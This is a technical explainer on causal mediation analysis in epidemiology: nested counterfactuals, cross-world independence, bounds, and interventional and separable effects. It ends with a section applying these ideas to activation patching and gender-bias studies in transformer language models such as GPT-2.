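Daniel, De Stavola and colleagues (2015), in *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators*, work through the case of two mediators, M₁ and M₂, where M₁ affects M₂. The treatment can then reach the outcome through M₁ alone, through M₂ alone, through both in turn, or through neither. The nested counterfactual needs four treatment values, one for each path:

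Y(a, M₁(a'), M₂(a'', M₁(a''')))

With one mediator, we could change the treatment or the mediator first, which gave two ways to split the total effect. With two mediators, we can switch the four paths from untreated to treated in 24 orders (4 × 3 × 2 × 1), and each order gives a valid decomposition. Each path's effect has eight versions, depending on which of the other three paths are set to treated, so there are 32 effects. With three mediators, there are eight paths and 40,320 decompositions.

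Most of these effects are not identifiable. M₁ appears twice in the nested counterfactual, once as a direct cause of the outcome and once as a cause of M₂. If a' and a''' differ, we need to know how M₁(0) and M₁(1) are related in the same person. Only eight of the 32 effects avoid this problem: four versions of the direct effect and four of the effect through M₂ alone. No version of the effect through M₁ alone, or through both mediators, is identifiable. Each of the 24 decompositions includes one effect of each type, so researchers cannot estimate any complete decomposition without a further assumption.

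Daniel and colleagues suggest varying the missing quantity. They assume M₁ is normally distributed given the treatment and covariates, then try correlations between M₁(0) and M₁(1) ranging from zero to perfect. They applied this to 1,275 men in Izhevsk, Russia, to study how heavy drinking raises blood pressure. M₁ was body mass index, and M₂ was the level of the enzyme GGT, which body weight also affects.

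Heavy drinkers had systolic blood pressure 7.6 mmHg higher after adjustment (95% confidence interval 3.9 to 11.4). The estimates for the four paths, across all eight versions and three choices of correlation, were:

| Path from heavy drinking to blood pressure | Range of estimates (mmHg) |
|---|---|
| Neither body mass index nor GGT | 4.88 to 5.26 |
| Body mass index alone | −0.54 to −0.18 |
| GGT alone | 2.85 to 3.19 |
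| Both | −0.14 to 0.06 |

Neither the unknown correlation nor the choice of decomposition affected the results much. But Daniel and colleagues found only weak evidence of interactions, and little of the effect passed through body mass index. The infection example, in which recovery depends entirely on how L and M combine, shows that we can't expect results to be this stable elsewhere. Their analysis also tests only the correlation, not the other assumptions. GGT may partly reflect how much the men really drank, which a yes-or-no measure of heavy drinking records poorly. This would inflate the estimated effect through GGT.

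The problem disappears if M₁ does not affect M₂. There are then only three paths, with 12 effects and six decompositions, all identifiable if nothing else confounds the relationships. In *Identification and Sensitivity Analysis for Multiple Causal Mechanisms*, Imai and Yamamoto (2013) consider both this case and the one where one mediator affects the other. According to Daniel and colleagues, Imai and Yamamoto handle the second case by treating M₁ as a treatment-induced confounder and dividing the total effect into the part that passes through M₂ and the rest. They have to restrict how the treatment and the mediator interact, although less severely than Robins and Greenland (1992), who allowed no interaction.

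### Combining the mediators

Researchers can avoid splitting the paths that leave M₁ by counting all of them as part of the effect through M₁. The total effect then has three parts: the effect through M₁ (whether or not it continues through M₂), the effect through M₂ alone, and the effect through neither. Daniel and colleagues show that each part is identifiable under their no-confounding assumptions. Counting the shared path as part of the effect through M₂ instead does not work in general, because it again requires two values of M₁. In the reading programme example, the school could report the programme's effect through reading, including the extra homework that better reading leads to, and its effect through homework with reading unchanged, but not the whole effect that passes through homework.

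A coarser option is to treat L and M as one block and apply the mediation formula to the pair. The direct effect is the part that passes through neither of them, and the indirect effect is the part that passes through at least one. In the infection example, the direct effect compares no treatment with giving patients the drug while both the type and the medicine keep their untreated values. The type and medicine always match, so everyone recovers, and the block's direct and indirect effects are zero in both the stable and the switching model. In the linear example, the indirect effect through the block is 19 of the programme's 23 marks.

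Treating homework and reading skill as a block also requires that no unmeasured variable confound reading skill with exam scores. Before, we needed reading skill only to adjust for the confounding of homework with exam scores. If the treatment changes another variable that affects both the block and the outcome, that variable has to join the block too.

Researchers who analyse homework and reading as a block cannot tell whether homework, reading or the combination is responsible, which is often what they wanted to know. In research on health inequalities, where socio-economic circumstances influence most confounders, the block could include housing, diet, schooling and stress. The estimate would then show that these factors together carry much of the effect of poverty on health, but not which of them a policy should change. Researchers who need an answer about one mediator can instead estimate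 effects that can still be identified despite such confounding. *Inverse probability weighting-based mediation analysis for microbiome data* (2026) does this by replacing each person's mediator value with a random draw.

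## Can the assumptions be tested, and what can be estimated without them?

Drawing the mediator at random also removes the need for cross-world independence, which the mediation formula requires even when the treatment changes no confounder. Cross-world independence means that, among patients with the same C, the amount of aspirin they would take without the drug, M(0), is unrelated to how they would fare on the drug with a given aspirin dose, Y(1, m). No experiment that sets only the drug and the aspirin dose can show whether this holds.

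### Three coins and two models

Suppose a drug works only when taken with the right one of two painkillers, M = 0 or M = 1, and the right one differs between patients. For each patient we toss three fair coins, U, V and W. The patient would choose painkiller M(0) = U without the drug and M(1) = V with it. Nobody recovers without the drug, so Y(0, m) = 0.

In the linked model, Y(1, m) = 1 when m = U, so the painkiller that works is the one the patient would have chosen without the drug. In the unlinked model, Y(1, m) = 1 when m = W, so the painkiller that works is unrelated to what the patient would choose.

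| Experiment | Linked model | Unlinked model |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the drug | Nobody recovers | Nobody recovers |
| Give the drug and let patients choose a painkiller | Half recover, whichever they choose | Half recover, whichever they choose |
| Give the drug and assign a painkiller | Half recover | Half recover |

Before assigning a painkiller, researchers could also ask treated patients which one they were about to take. The answer would reveal only V, which in both models is unrelated to recovery with an assigned painkiller.

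If we could give all patients the drug with the painkiller they would have chosen without the drug, everyone would recover in the linked model and half would recover in the unlinked one. The average of Y(1, M(0)) is therefore 1 in the linked model and 0.5 in the unlinked one, but the mediation formula gives 0.5 for both. The total effect is 50 percentage points in both models. In the linked model, it is the sum of a pure direct effect of 100 points and a total indirect effect of −50 points. The indirect effect is negative because the drug leads half of the patients to switch away from the painkiller that works for them. In the unlinked model, the pure direct effect is 50 points and the total indirect effect is zero. Only a crossover trial without carry-over could distinguish the two models.

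An experiment can, however, detect ordinary confounding between mediator and outcome. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (Robins, Richardson and Shpitser, 2020) describes comparing two trials, one that randomises only the treatment and one that randomises both treatment and mediator. If treated patients who chose a painkiller recover at a different rate from treated patients who were randomly assigned it, something confounds the painkiller with recovery. In both coin models the two rates agree. Robins and colleagues accept that such agreement would make most investigators more confident in cross-world independence as well, but it cannot establish that independence.

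### What does a causal graph assume?

The graph with arrows A → M, M → Y and A → Y can stand for two different sets of assumptions. Pearl reads it as a system of structural equations in which U_A, U_M and U_Y are independent, which implies cross-world independence. Robins proposed a weaker model in 1986. It requires A, M(a) and Y(a, m) to be independent for each fixed pair of values a and m, but does not restrict how M(0) relates to Y(1, m).

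The linked coin model satisfies Robins's assumptions but violates Pearl's, because the coin U affects both the choice of painkiller and the outcome. Robins and colleagues point out that calling a graph "the true causal graph" makes no sense until we specify which assumptions it represents.

Robins and Richardson argued in 2010 for making only assumptions that an experiment could check. The statistician Philip Dawid had objected more generally, in *Causal Inference Without Counterfactuals* (2000), to any conclusion that depends on how one person's outcomes under different treatments are related, since no data can reveal that relationship.

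Pearl accepts that the extra assumptions can't be tested, but he considers them "conceptually meaningful" and not very different from the assumption of no common causes that researchers routinely make. In his view, an expert who judges whether anything affects both aspirin use and recovery is already making the judgement that mediation analysis requires.

The comparison is partly fair, because observational studies also rest on assumptions that their own data cannot test. But a later trial could show that an observational study was wrong, while no trial of the drug and the painkiller could show that a claim about Y(1, M(0)) was wrong.

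Defenders of independent errors have also argued that realistic cases rarely satisfy the weaker model without satisfying the stronger one. Robins and colleagues reply with an invented study of ivermectin, a drug for river blindness. The treatment A is whether a person is selected for a trial, the mediator M is whether they take ivermectin, and the outcome Y is poor vision nine months later. Inside the trial, researchers assign ivermectin at random. They also open a clinic that offers immune-suppressing drugs, because ivermectin kills larvae in the eye and the body's reaction to the dead larvae can damage sight. People outside the trial buy ivermectin from local shops and have no such clinic.

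Some people are more willing than others to take medicine. Outside the trial, willingness affects who takes ivermectin but has no other effect on vision, because there is no clinic to visit. Inside the trial, willingness cannot affect who takes ivermectin, but it affects who accepts the clinic's drugs. Willingness therefore doesn't confound the effect of ivermectin on vision in either setting, yet it affects both M(0) and Y(1, m).

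Suppose half of the people are willing, and only they would buy ivermectin. In the trial, vision is poor in 10% of willing people who take ivermectin, 30% of unwilling people who take it, and 40% of people who do not take it. If everyone had access to the clinic but chose for themselves whether to take ivermectin, the rate of poor vision would be 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 40% = 25%. The mediation formula instead uses the trial's average of 20% for people on ivermectin, which gives 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 40% = 30%.

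### When is cross-world independence plausible?

Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, call a variable like willingness a cross-world confounder. Their example is knee replacement surgery, which may improve older people's quality of life by helping them to walk faster. They imagine a gene that damages the knee joint and also causes bad scarring. Without surgery, the gene affects quality of life only by slowing people's walking. After surgery, it no longer affects walking speed, because the joint is artificial, but the scars lower quality of life.

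This example assumes that scars do not affect walking. If they do, scarring is a treatment-induced confounder, and the mediation formula fails for that reason too. Researchers therefore have to rule out both a confounder that the treatment changes and a trait that affects the mediator under one treatment and the outcome under the other. Many researchers check only for the confounder. Andrews and Didelez acknowledge that realistic examples of such a trait are harder to imagine, and that ruling them out takes detailed knowledge of the biology. One place to look is where the treatment changes which of a person's traits matter, as it does in the ivermectin and knee examples.

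For a mediator that is either absent or present, and with no ordinary confounding, we can write the formula's error exactly:

**E[Y(1, M(0))] = mediation formula + Cov(M(0), Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0))**

The covariance is positive if the people who would have the mediator without treatment also benefit more from it under treatment. In the ivermectin example, the drug lowers the rate of poor vision by 30 points among willing people and 10 points among unwilling people. The covariance is −5 points, the difference between 30% and 25%. A trait that raised or lowered everyone's outcome by the same amount, with or without the mediator, would cause no error.

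Andrews and Didelez calculated the error for 327,680 combinations of parameter values that they considered plausible for the knee example. With a continuous measure of quality of life, the error was zero unless the gene changed the effect of walking speed on quality of life. In the worst cases, it exceeded three times the standard deviation of the unexplained variation in the outcome. With a yes-or-no measure, the error never exceeded about four percentage points, but that could still be a large share of the effect. In one case, the true pure direct effect was −5.5 points and the formula gave −1.7.

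### Bounds without cross-world independence

Researchers who drop the assumption can still calculate the range of values that fit the data. Suppose the mediator and outcome are both yes-or-no variables and there is no ordinary confounding. The average of Y(1, M(0)) is then the sum of two probabilities:

P(M(0) = 0 and Y(1, 0) = 1) + P(M(0) = 1 and Y(1, 1) = 1)

The data give the probability of each event separately, but not of both together. If two events have probabilities p and q, the probability that both occur is at most the smaller of p and q. It is at least p + q − 1, or zero if that is negative. Robins and Richardson used these limits to bound the pure direct effect.

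In the aspirin trial, 80% of patients would take no aspirin without the drug, and 20% would recover on the drug without aspirin. The share of patients for whom both are true lies between 0 and 20%. Similarly, 20% would take aspirin without the drug and 80% would recover on the drug with aspirin, so the share for whom both of these are true also lies between 0 and 20%. The average of Y(1, M(0)) is the sum of the two shares, so it lies between 0 and 0.40.

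| Effect in the aspirin trial | Mediation formula | Bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Pure direct effect | 18 points | −14 to 26 points |
| Total indirect effect | 30 points | 22 to 62 points |

The total indirect effect is positive whether or not cross-world independence holds, but the pure direct effect could be positive or negative. These bounds still assume no ordinary confounding between aspirin and recovery. In the coin example, the bounds on the average of Y(1, M(0)) are 0 and 1, so the data don't narrow its possible range.

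Andrews and Didelez recommend reporting the bounds whenever possible, because the bounds separate what the data support from what the cross-world assumption adds. When the true effect was −5.5 points, the bounds ran from −42 to 57. Other researchers find ranges like this too wide to use and prefer sensitivity analysis, but in 2020 Andrews and Didelez knew of no sensitivity analysis designed for cross-world confounders.

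To get a single number, we have to replace cross-world independence with another assumption. Robins and Greenland showed in 1992 that assuming treatment and mediator do not interact in any individual is enough. *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* (Miles, 2022) relaxes this slightly, requiring only that the interaction average zero among people with the same M(0) and covariates. Under either condition, the total effect minus the controlled direct effect equals the natural indirect effect, even with a treatment-induced confounder. The aspirin example satisfies neither condition, because the drug works much better with aspirin.

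### Fixing the mediator

The controlled direct effect requires no such assumption, because it involves no nested counterfactual. It also allows for a treatment-induced confounder, provided that researchers measure it. Among people with the same covariates, if nothing else confounds the relationships:

E[Y(a, m)] = Σₗ E[Y | A = a, L = l, M = m] × P(L = l | A = a)

For the reading programme, we compare students who read equally well, so that reading does not confound homework with scores. We then average over the reading skill that students have in each arm, so that the effect still includes any improvement in reading due to the programme. With homework fixed, the effect in the linear example is 14 marks, of which four are direct and ten come through better reading.

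A drawback of the controlled direct effect is that it has no corresponding indirect effect. It also requires a realistic way to set the mediator. Giving every patient two aspirin tablets is feasible, but it is much less clear what it would mean to set every patient's blood pressure or anxiety to a stated level.

### Drawing the mediator at random

Interventional effects keep the idea of an indirect effect but stop holding each person's mediator at their own counterfactual value. Let G(0) be a random draw from the distribution of M(0) among people with the same covariates, and let G(1) be the corresponding draw for M(1). The effects are:

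- interventional direct effect: the average of Y(1, G(0)) − Y(0, G(0))
- interventional indirect effect: the average of Y(1, G(1)) − Y(1, G(0)).

In the school example, Y(1, G(0)) is a student's outcome if we put them in the programme and assign them an amount of homework drawn at random from the amounts similar students do outside it. As with natural effects, each effect has a second version that keeps the other variable at its opposite value. Nguyen and colleagues explain that we define natural effects for each individual, but interventional effects only for groups of people who share the same covariates.

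Because the draw is random, it cannot be related to anything else about the person. Cross-world independence therefore holds by design, and we need only the distribution of M(0), not its relationship to the outcome. Among people with the same covariates, this gives:

**E[Y(1, G(0))] = Σₘ Σₗ E[Y | A = 1, L = l, M = m] × P(L = l | A = 1) × P(M = m | A = 0)**

If there is no treatment-induced confounder, the formula no longer involves L and reduces to the mediation formula. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that we can therefore drop the assumption of cross-world independence, change the definitions and keep the same formulas. In the aspirin trial, the estimate is still 32%, but it now means the recovery rate if every patient took the drug and a lottery gave aspirin to a fifth of them.

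In *Direct effect models*, van der Laan and Petersen (2008) obtained the same direct effect differently, by averaging the controlled direct effects and weighting each mediator value by how common it is without treatment. This requires only that the treatment and the mediator are each as good as random given what came before it.

However, a random draw can separate the mediator from the traits that make it useful. In the infection example, everyone recovers because doctors match the medicine to the type of infection. If we drew the medicine at random, half of the patients would get the wrong one. The interventional direct and indirect effects are zero in both the stable and the switching model. Yet the total indirect effect in the switching model is 100 points, because without the change in medicine, the drug would harm every patient.

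### Miles's objection

Miles identified the reverse problem, that an interventional indirect effect can be large when nobody has a mediated effect. Under his proposed sharp null criterion, any measure of an indirect effect should be zero if changing each person's mediator from M(0) to M(1) would leave their outcome unchanged. Natural indirect effects satisfy this criterion because they are averages of those individual changes in outcome.

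A simplified version of his counterexample uses two equal groups of students:

| Group | Homework without programme | Homework with programme | Who passes the exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuadable | No | Yes | Passes with the programme and fails without it, whatever the homework |
| Diligent | Yes | Yes | Passes if they do homework, with or without the programme |

Only persuadable students change how much homework they do because of the programme, and homework affects results only for diligent students, so no student passes or fails because the programme changed their homework.

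Suppose everyone is in the programme, and whether each student does homework is drawn at random. If the draw uses the programme's distribution, everyone does homework and passes. If it uses the distribution from outside the programme, each student has a 50% chance of doing homework. All of the persuadable students still pass, but only half of the diligent ones do, so the pass rate is 75%. The interventional indirect effect is the difference between the two pass rates, 25 points.

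The interventional direct effect is 50 points, so the two effects add up to 75. The programme's total effect is only 50, because it makes only the persuadable students pass. The sum of the two effects is the difference between two lotteries that assign homework, which need not equal the programme's effect when students choose their own homework.

If the school could tell the groups apart beforehand, it would draw homework separately within each group and get an indirect effect of zero. In Miles's version, a treatment-induced confounder distinguishes the groups, and the treatment reverses its values. He also makes the mediator slightly random so that positivity holds. The interventional indirect effect can then be arbitrarily close to 25 points in either direction. If the mediated effect is positive for 10% of people and zero for everyone else, the interventional effect can even have the wrong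 sign, reaching almost −15 points.

VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen had already argued in 2017 that this kind of case would arise only in extremely unusual settings, because the people whose mediator responds to the treatment would have to be entirely different from those whose outcome responds to the mediator. Miles answers that researchers who rely on this argument should state it as an assumption. He also proves that some overlap between the two groups does not guarantee the right sign.

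The assumption seems reasonable for many treatments, so a non-zero interventional effect is often some evidence of mediation. It is weaker evidence of the amount of mediation, because partial separation between the groups can distort the estimate even when the true effect is not zero.

Two later proposals respond by changing the definition again. *Non-agency interventions for causal mediation in the presence of intermediate confounding* (Díaz, 2024) defines effects by altering the information that passes along the arrows of the graph, instead of setting the mediator itself. *Recanting twins* (Vo and colleagues, 2024) replaces the treatment-induced confounder with a random draw from its own distribution where it would otherwise need two values at once. Both aim for effects that researchers can identify despite such a confounder and that are zero when the mechanism operates in nobody. The effects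 in *Recanting twins* equal the natural path-specific effects when there is no treatment-induced confounder, but otherwise they are new quantities whose meaning researchers have to explain.

Another reply is that interventional effects can answer questions that are not about mechanisms. In research on health disparities, the interventional effect is how much a gap in health would change if a disadvantaged group had the same distribution of, say, income as an advantaged one. This is useful to know whether or not group membership caused the difference in income. Miles agrees, and objects only to presenting the result as mediation.

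His analysis of HIV patients in Nigeria shows how much the wording matters. It compares two drug regimens, with adherence as the mediator and failure to suppress the virus as the outcome. The estimated indirect effect was 0.14 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Even if the estimate were exact, interpreted as an interventional effect it would mean only that failure would be 0.14 points more common if patients on one regimen had their adherence drawn from that regimen's distribution instead of the other's. It would not show that adherence mediates the effect for any patient.

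### Splitting the treatment

Separable effects avoid nested counterfactuals by dividing the treatment into components instead of intervening on the mediator. Robins and Richardson developed the idea from their example of nicotine-free cigarettes. Let N be exposure to nicotine and O exposure to everything else in a cigarette. In existing data, smokers have both and non-smokers have neither, so N = O = A. A nicotine-free cigarette would give N = 0 and O = 1. The separable direct effect is the average of Y(n = 0, o = 1) − Y(n = 0, o = 0), and the separable indirect effect is the average of Y(n = 1, o = 1) − Y(n = 0, o = 1).

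Robins and colleagues show that two conditions are enough to predict the effect of the new cigarette from an ordinary trial of giving up smoking:

- The distribution of blood pressure depends on nicotine but not on the other components.
- Among people with the same blood pressure, the rate of heart attacks depends on the other components but not on nicotine.

The prediction then takes three lines:

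E[Y(n = 0, o = 1)]
= Σₘ E[Y(n = 0, o = 1) | M(n = 0, o = 1) = m] × P(M(n = 0, o = 1) = m)
= Σₘ E[Y(n = 1, o = 1) | M(n = 1, o = 1) = m] × P(M(n = 0, o = 0) = m)
= Σₘ E[Y | A = 1, M = m] × P(M = m | A = 0)

The second line applies the two conditions, and the third follows because the trial includes people with both components and people with neither. The result is again the mediation formula, but here it predicts the outcome of an experiment that someone could run.

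That experiment would have four arms, one for each combination of N and O. Researchers could check whether blood pressure differs between people who smoke nicotine-free cigarettes and nonsmokers, and whether smokers with the same blood pressure have the same heart attack rate with and without nicotine. They could also compare the heart attack rate in the nicotine-free arm with the prediction. Two further arms, with ordinary cigarettes and with no smoking, would show whether N and O together make up the whole treatment.

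The same test would work for the manufacturer who wants to stop the drug from causing headaches. The aspirin trial predicts that 32% of patients on the new version will recover. If those who still take aspirin are the chronically ill patients described earlier, only 26% will recover, and the new trial would show that the prediction was wrong.

These tests apply to averages. If the drug's other components led some patients to take more aspirin and equally many to take less, the average would not change and the trial would not detect these effects.

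A treatment-induced confounder makes the predictions harder. Suppose the school can remove the homework assignments from its programme and keep the reading lessons. If reading skill responds only to the lessons, we can predict the results of the reduced programme from existing data. In the linear example, scores would fall by three marks, rather than by the natural indirect effect of nine marks, because students would still do the extra homework that results from better reading. If reading skill responds to both the lessons and the assignments, we generally cannot predict the results from existing data, although a four-arm trial would still measure them directly.

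The main limitation is that the components have to exist. Labelling two copies of the treatment N and O satisfies the algebra but leaves nothing for an experiment to assign separately. The method can still be used when the components always occur together in the data. *Addressing an extreme positivity violation to distinguish the causal effects of surgery* (2025) applies it to surgery and anaesthesia, which patients normally receive together. But it is hard to see how anyone could divide a knee replacement into a part that affects walking speed and a part that affects everything else.

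The river blindness study has such components, because researchers could open a clinic without assigning ivermectin. People would have to decide whether to buy the drug before they heard about the clinic, so that the clinic did not influence their choice. With the figures used earlier, 25% of them would have poor vision instead of the predicted 30%. The difference would reveal a cross-world confounder that no trial assigning only A and M could detect.

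## How is mediation measured inside a neural network?

Finding Y(1, M(0)) for a single patient would require returning the patient to their original state between treatments. Researchers can do the equivalent with a neural network. They run the network on one input, record a number it computes along the way, and then run it on a different input, replacing the number it computes at the same point with the recorded one. Nothing carries over between runs, because a trained network's parameters stay the same.

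### What happens inside a transformer

Most of this research concerns transformers, the type of network behind today's large language models. A language model takes a piece of text, the prompt, and computes a probability for each possible next word. A transformer first converts every word of the prompt into a long list of numbers, its embedding. The list passes through a series of layers, and each layer adds its output to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream.

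Each layer contains several attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). An attention head moves information between words. For each word, it computes a set of weights that add up to one, uses them to average information from that word and the earlier ones, and adds the result to the word's stream. The MLP processes each word's stream separately. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, or 144 heads.

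Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, write a layer as two equations. If x is the stream that enters the layer and h₁ to hₙ are its heads, then:

- z = x + h₁(x) + … + hₙ(x)
- stream leaving the layer = z + MLP(z)

After the last layer, the network converts the final word's stream into probabilities for the next word. Because every component adds to the stream instead of replacing it, information can always bypass a component. The path around an attention head carries the incoming stream and the outputs of the other heads in the same layer.

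### The network as a causal model

A forward pass is a single run of the network from prompt to output. It is a system of structural equations like the one for the drug, except that we know every function in it.

| | Drug trial | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | A patient | A sentence |
| Treatment (A) | The drug | A change to the sentence |
| Mediator (M) | Aspirin intake | An activation |
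| Outcome (Y) | Recovery | A score based on the output probabilities |

*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, treats the network's entire computation as a causal graph in which every component mediates between input and output. That graph is too large to understand directly, so researchers choose which activations to study.

### Activation patching in four runs

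Activation patching means running the network on one prompt while replacing a chosen activation with its value from another prompt. Suppose the mediator is the output of one attention head. Let h₁ be its output on the treatment prompt and h₀ its output on the reference prompt, and let r₁ and r₀ be everything that bypasses it. The rest of the network receives the sum of the two parts. Four runs give the four outcomes:

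| Run | Stream after the heads | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment prompt | r₁ + h₁ | Y(1) |
| Reference prompt | r₀ + h₀ | Y(0) |
| Noising: treatment prompt with the head's reference output | r₁ + h₀ | Y(1, M(0)) |
| Denoising: reference prompt with the head's treatment output | r₀ + h₁ | Y(0, M(1)) |

The network recomputes everything after the patch, so a change in the head's output affects later components as it would in a normal run. The terms "noising" and "denoising" come from studies that compare a "clean" prompt, on which the model performs some task, with a "corrupted" version of it. The clean prompt is the treatment and the corrupted prompt is the reference. Noising puts an activation from the corrupted run into the clean run, and denoising does the reverse.

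Noising keeps the prompt at its treatment value and changes only the mediator, so the difference in score, Y(1) − Y(1, M(0)), is the total indirect effect. Denoising changes the score by Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0), which is the pure indirect effect. The noising run also gives the pure direct effect, Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0).

For example, suppose the stream is a single number. On the treatment prompt, the bypass contributes 1 and the head contributes 2, so the stream is 3. On the reference prompt, both contribute 0, so the stream is 0. The rest of the network outputs the amount by which the stream exceeds 1, or 0 if it does not. The score is then 2 on the treatment prompt and 0 on the reference prompt.

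Noising reduces the stream from 3 to 1 and the score from 2 to 0, so the total indirect effect is 2. Denoising raises the stream from 0 to 2 and the score from 0 to 1, so the pure indirect effect is 1. The difference of 1 is the mediated interaction, which arises because the head's contribution adds to the score in full only when the bypass has already raised the stream to the threshold.

### Gender bias in GPT-2

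In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) brought mediation analysis to the study of language models. They introduced the method with Pearl's aspirin example and applied it to GPT-2 to learn which parts of the model carry gender bias from the prompt to the output.

In their worked example, the model follows the prompt "The nurse said that" with "she" with a probability of 22.4% and "he" with a probability of 3.1%. The outcome is the probability of the pronoun that goes against the stereotype divided by that of the pronoun that fits it. Here it is 3.1 / 22.4, or about 0.14, whereas a model with no bias would score 1. The treatment replaces "nurse" with "man", which raises the probability of "he" to 31.5% and lowers that of "she" to 2.4%, so the ratio rises to 13.1.

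Vig and colleagues measured each effect as a proportional change from the reference ratio:

- total effect: the average of Y(1) / Y(0) − 1
- pure direct effect: the average of Y(1, M(0)) / Y(0) − 1
- pure indirect effect: the average of Y(0, M(1)) / Y(0) − 1.

Vig and colleagues' indirect effect therefore comes from denoising. They used proportions because the ratio varies widely between sentences, but this can make the effects look enormous. For example, the total effect for the nurse sentence is about 93. If we consider only the two pronouns, the share of "he" rises from 12% to 93%, which is still a large change but easier to interpret. They repeated their analysis with other measures, including differences between probabilities, and report that the results held.

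The neuron experiments used 2,873 sentences, made by combining 17 templates with 169 professions. The average total effect was 112 in GPT-2 small and 0.12 in a copy of the model with random parameters, so the bias comes from training.

They then patched neurons, which here means single numbers in the stream at the profession word. Patching 4% of the neurons was enough to match the effect of patching all of them, and 57% of that group were in the embedding or the first layer. The embedding's importance is partly built into the experiment, because the two sentences differ by only one word, and patching that word's whole embedding is the same as changing the word. We learn more about how the network processes gender from the smaller rise in effects they found in the middle layers, especially since the random model did not show it.

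The experiments on attention heads used sentences with a pronoun that could refer to either of two people, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" implies that "she" is the nurse, which fits the stereotype that nurses are women, while "was screaming" implies that "she" is the farmer. The treatment changed "she" to "he", and the mediator was the set of attention weights from the pronoun to the earlier words. Patching these weights changes how much the head draws on each word, but not the information stored at that word.

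A few heads in the middle layers had much larger indirect effects than the rest. In *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*, the shorter conference version, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues added one head at a time, always choosing the one that increased the effect most, because testing every possible group of heads would take too many runs. Ten heads were enough to match the effect of patching all 144, and the first six chosen were in layers 4 and 5.

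Many of the other 134 heads reduced the effect, so the figure for all 144 heads includes some cancellation. The results for heads also describe the sentences in which the bias was clearest, because Vig and colleagues removed sentences with a negative total effect and then the quarter of the remaining sentences with the smallest effects. The average total effect in GPT-2 small was 0.25 in the selected sentences and 0.12 in the full set of 160.

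The effect was also concentrated in a few heads in Transformer-XL and XLNet, two other models that predict the next word. It was less consistently concentrated in BERT and two related models, which fill in missing words. In one version of BERT, the effect looked concentrated or spread out depending on how the researchers scored the two continuations.

### How researchers use patching now

According to Mueller and colleagues, this experiment encouraged many others that try to locate a model's behaviour in specific components. Their survey defines the indirect effect more loosely, as the change in a score when a mediator is changed from its normal value to an alternative one. The alternative can be the activation from another prompt, the average activation over many prompts, or zero.

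Measuring a natural effect requires setting the activation to the value it takes on a specific reference prompt. Setting it to zero on the treatment prompt instead gives an outcome of the form Y(1, m), where the mediator is fixed at a chosen value, as in a controlled direct effect. The result may still be useful, but it is neither the pure nor the total indirect effect.

Researchers have also expanded the range of mediators. They may patch a whole layer, a head, a single neuron or a group of neurons, although n neurons form 2ⁿ possible groups. Increasingly, they patch directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons, because concepts that people recognise often do not correspond to individual neurons. However, finding useful directions requires an additional tool, such as a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite activations as combinations of a few directions from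 a large set.

In 2026, Vaidyanathan and colleagues described patching as the standard way to rank components by importance and to evaluate circuits. A circuit is a subset of components that is thought to perform a particular task. To test one, researchers often replace the activations of everything outside it and measure how far the model's performance falls. If the replacements come from a reference prompt, the fall is the total indirect effect of all the components outside the circuit, treated as one mediator.

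Their own experiments cover attention heads in GPT-2 and in the Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, on tasks such as matching a verb to a singular or plural subject. For GPT-2 small, measuring both indirect effects for every head takes two ordinary runs and 288 patched runs per pair of prompts. The number of patched runs grows with the number of components, so researchers also use faster methods that approximate the effect of a patch.

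Noising has become the default, so many recent studies measure the total indirect effect, whereas Vig and colleagues measured the pure indirect effect. Both groups call their quantity the "natural indirect effect", so interpretability research has inherited the term's ambiguity from epidemiology.

### Mediation as a special case of causal abstraction

In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) place mediation analysis within a broader theory. They point out that in one sense we already know every causal fact about a network, because we know its parameters and the functions it computes, but we lack a description simple enough to understand. A causal abstraction is a simpler causal model whose variables correspond to groups of activations and which responds to interventions as the network does.

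Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network that receives two pairs of shapes and outputs "true" if both pairs match or if neither does. A simple algorithm for the task uses one variable per pair to record whether that pair matches, then checks whether the two variables are equal. They assign one group of neurons to each variable.

Suppose the network receives two triangles, then a triangle and a square. The answer is "false" because the first pair matches and the second does not. We then replace the values of the neurons for the first pair with their values from an input whose first pair does not match. According to the algorithm, the answer should now be "true", and the network's output changes accordingly. Geiger and colleagues built this network by hand to follow the algorithm, so the two agree for every such replacement. For a network trained on the task, they measure the share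 of replacements on which it agrees with the algorithm.

Mediation analysis corresponds to abstracting the network as a chain of three variables, from input to mediator to output. The chain has no direct arrow from input to output, so it can describe the network exactly only if patching the mediator alone reproduces the full effect of changing the prompt, that is, if Y(0, M(1)) = Y(1). If part of the effect bypasses the mediator, the chain is at best an approximation.

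Under the broader theory, a large indirect effect is not enough, because it measures how much a head changes the score but not what the head's activation represents. An abstraction assigns a meaning to the activation and so predicts the output after each patch. If even one prediction is wrong, the abstraction is not exact.

### Why the calculation needs no ignorability assumption

In a drug trial, we need ignorability assumptions because we see only one outcome for each patient. Vig and colleagues note that this problem doesn't arise with a language model, because researchers can obtain its output for the same sentence under any intervention.

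We don't need to assume treatment ignorability because we run every sentence through the network in both its reference and its treatment form. Mediator ignorability would often be false because the rest of the sentence influences both the activation and the output, just as chronic illness influenced both aspirin use and recovery. But a patched run combines the activation and the prompt for the same sentence, so the rest of the sentence stays fixed and we don't need the mediation formula.

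The same is true of cross-world independence. If each patient in the painkiller example were a program that we could rerun, we could run it without the drug, note which painkiller it selected, and run it again with the drug and that painkiller. The results would already reflect any relationship between M(0) and Y(1, m), so they would distinguish the linked model from the unlinked one.

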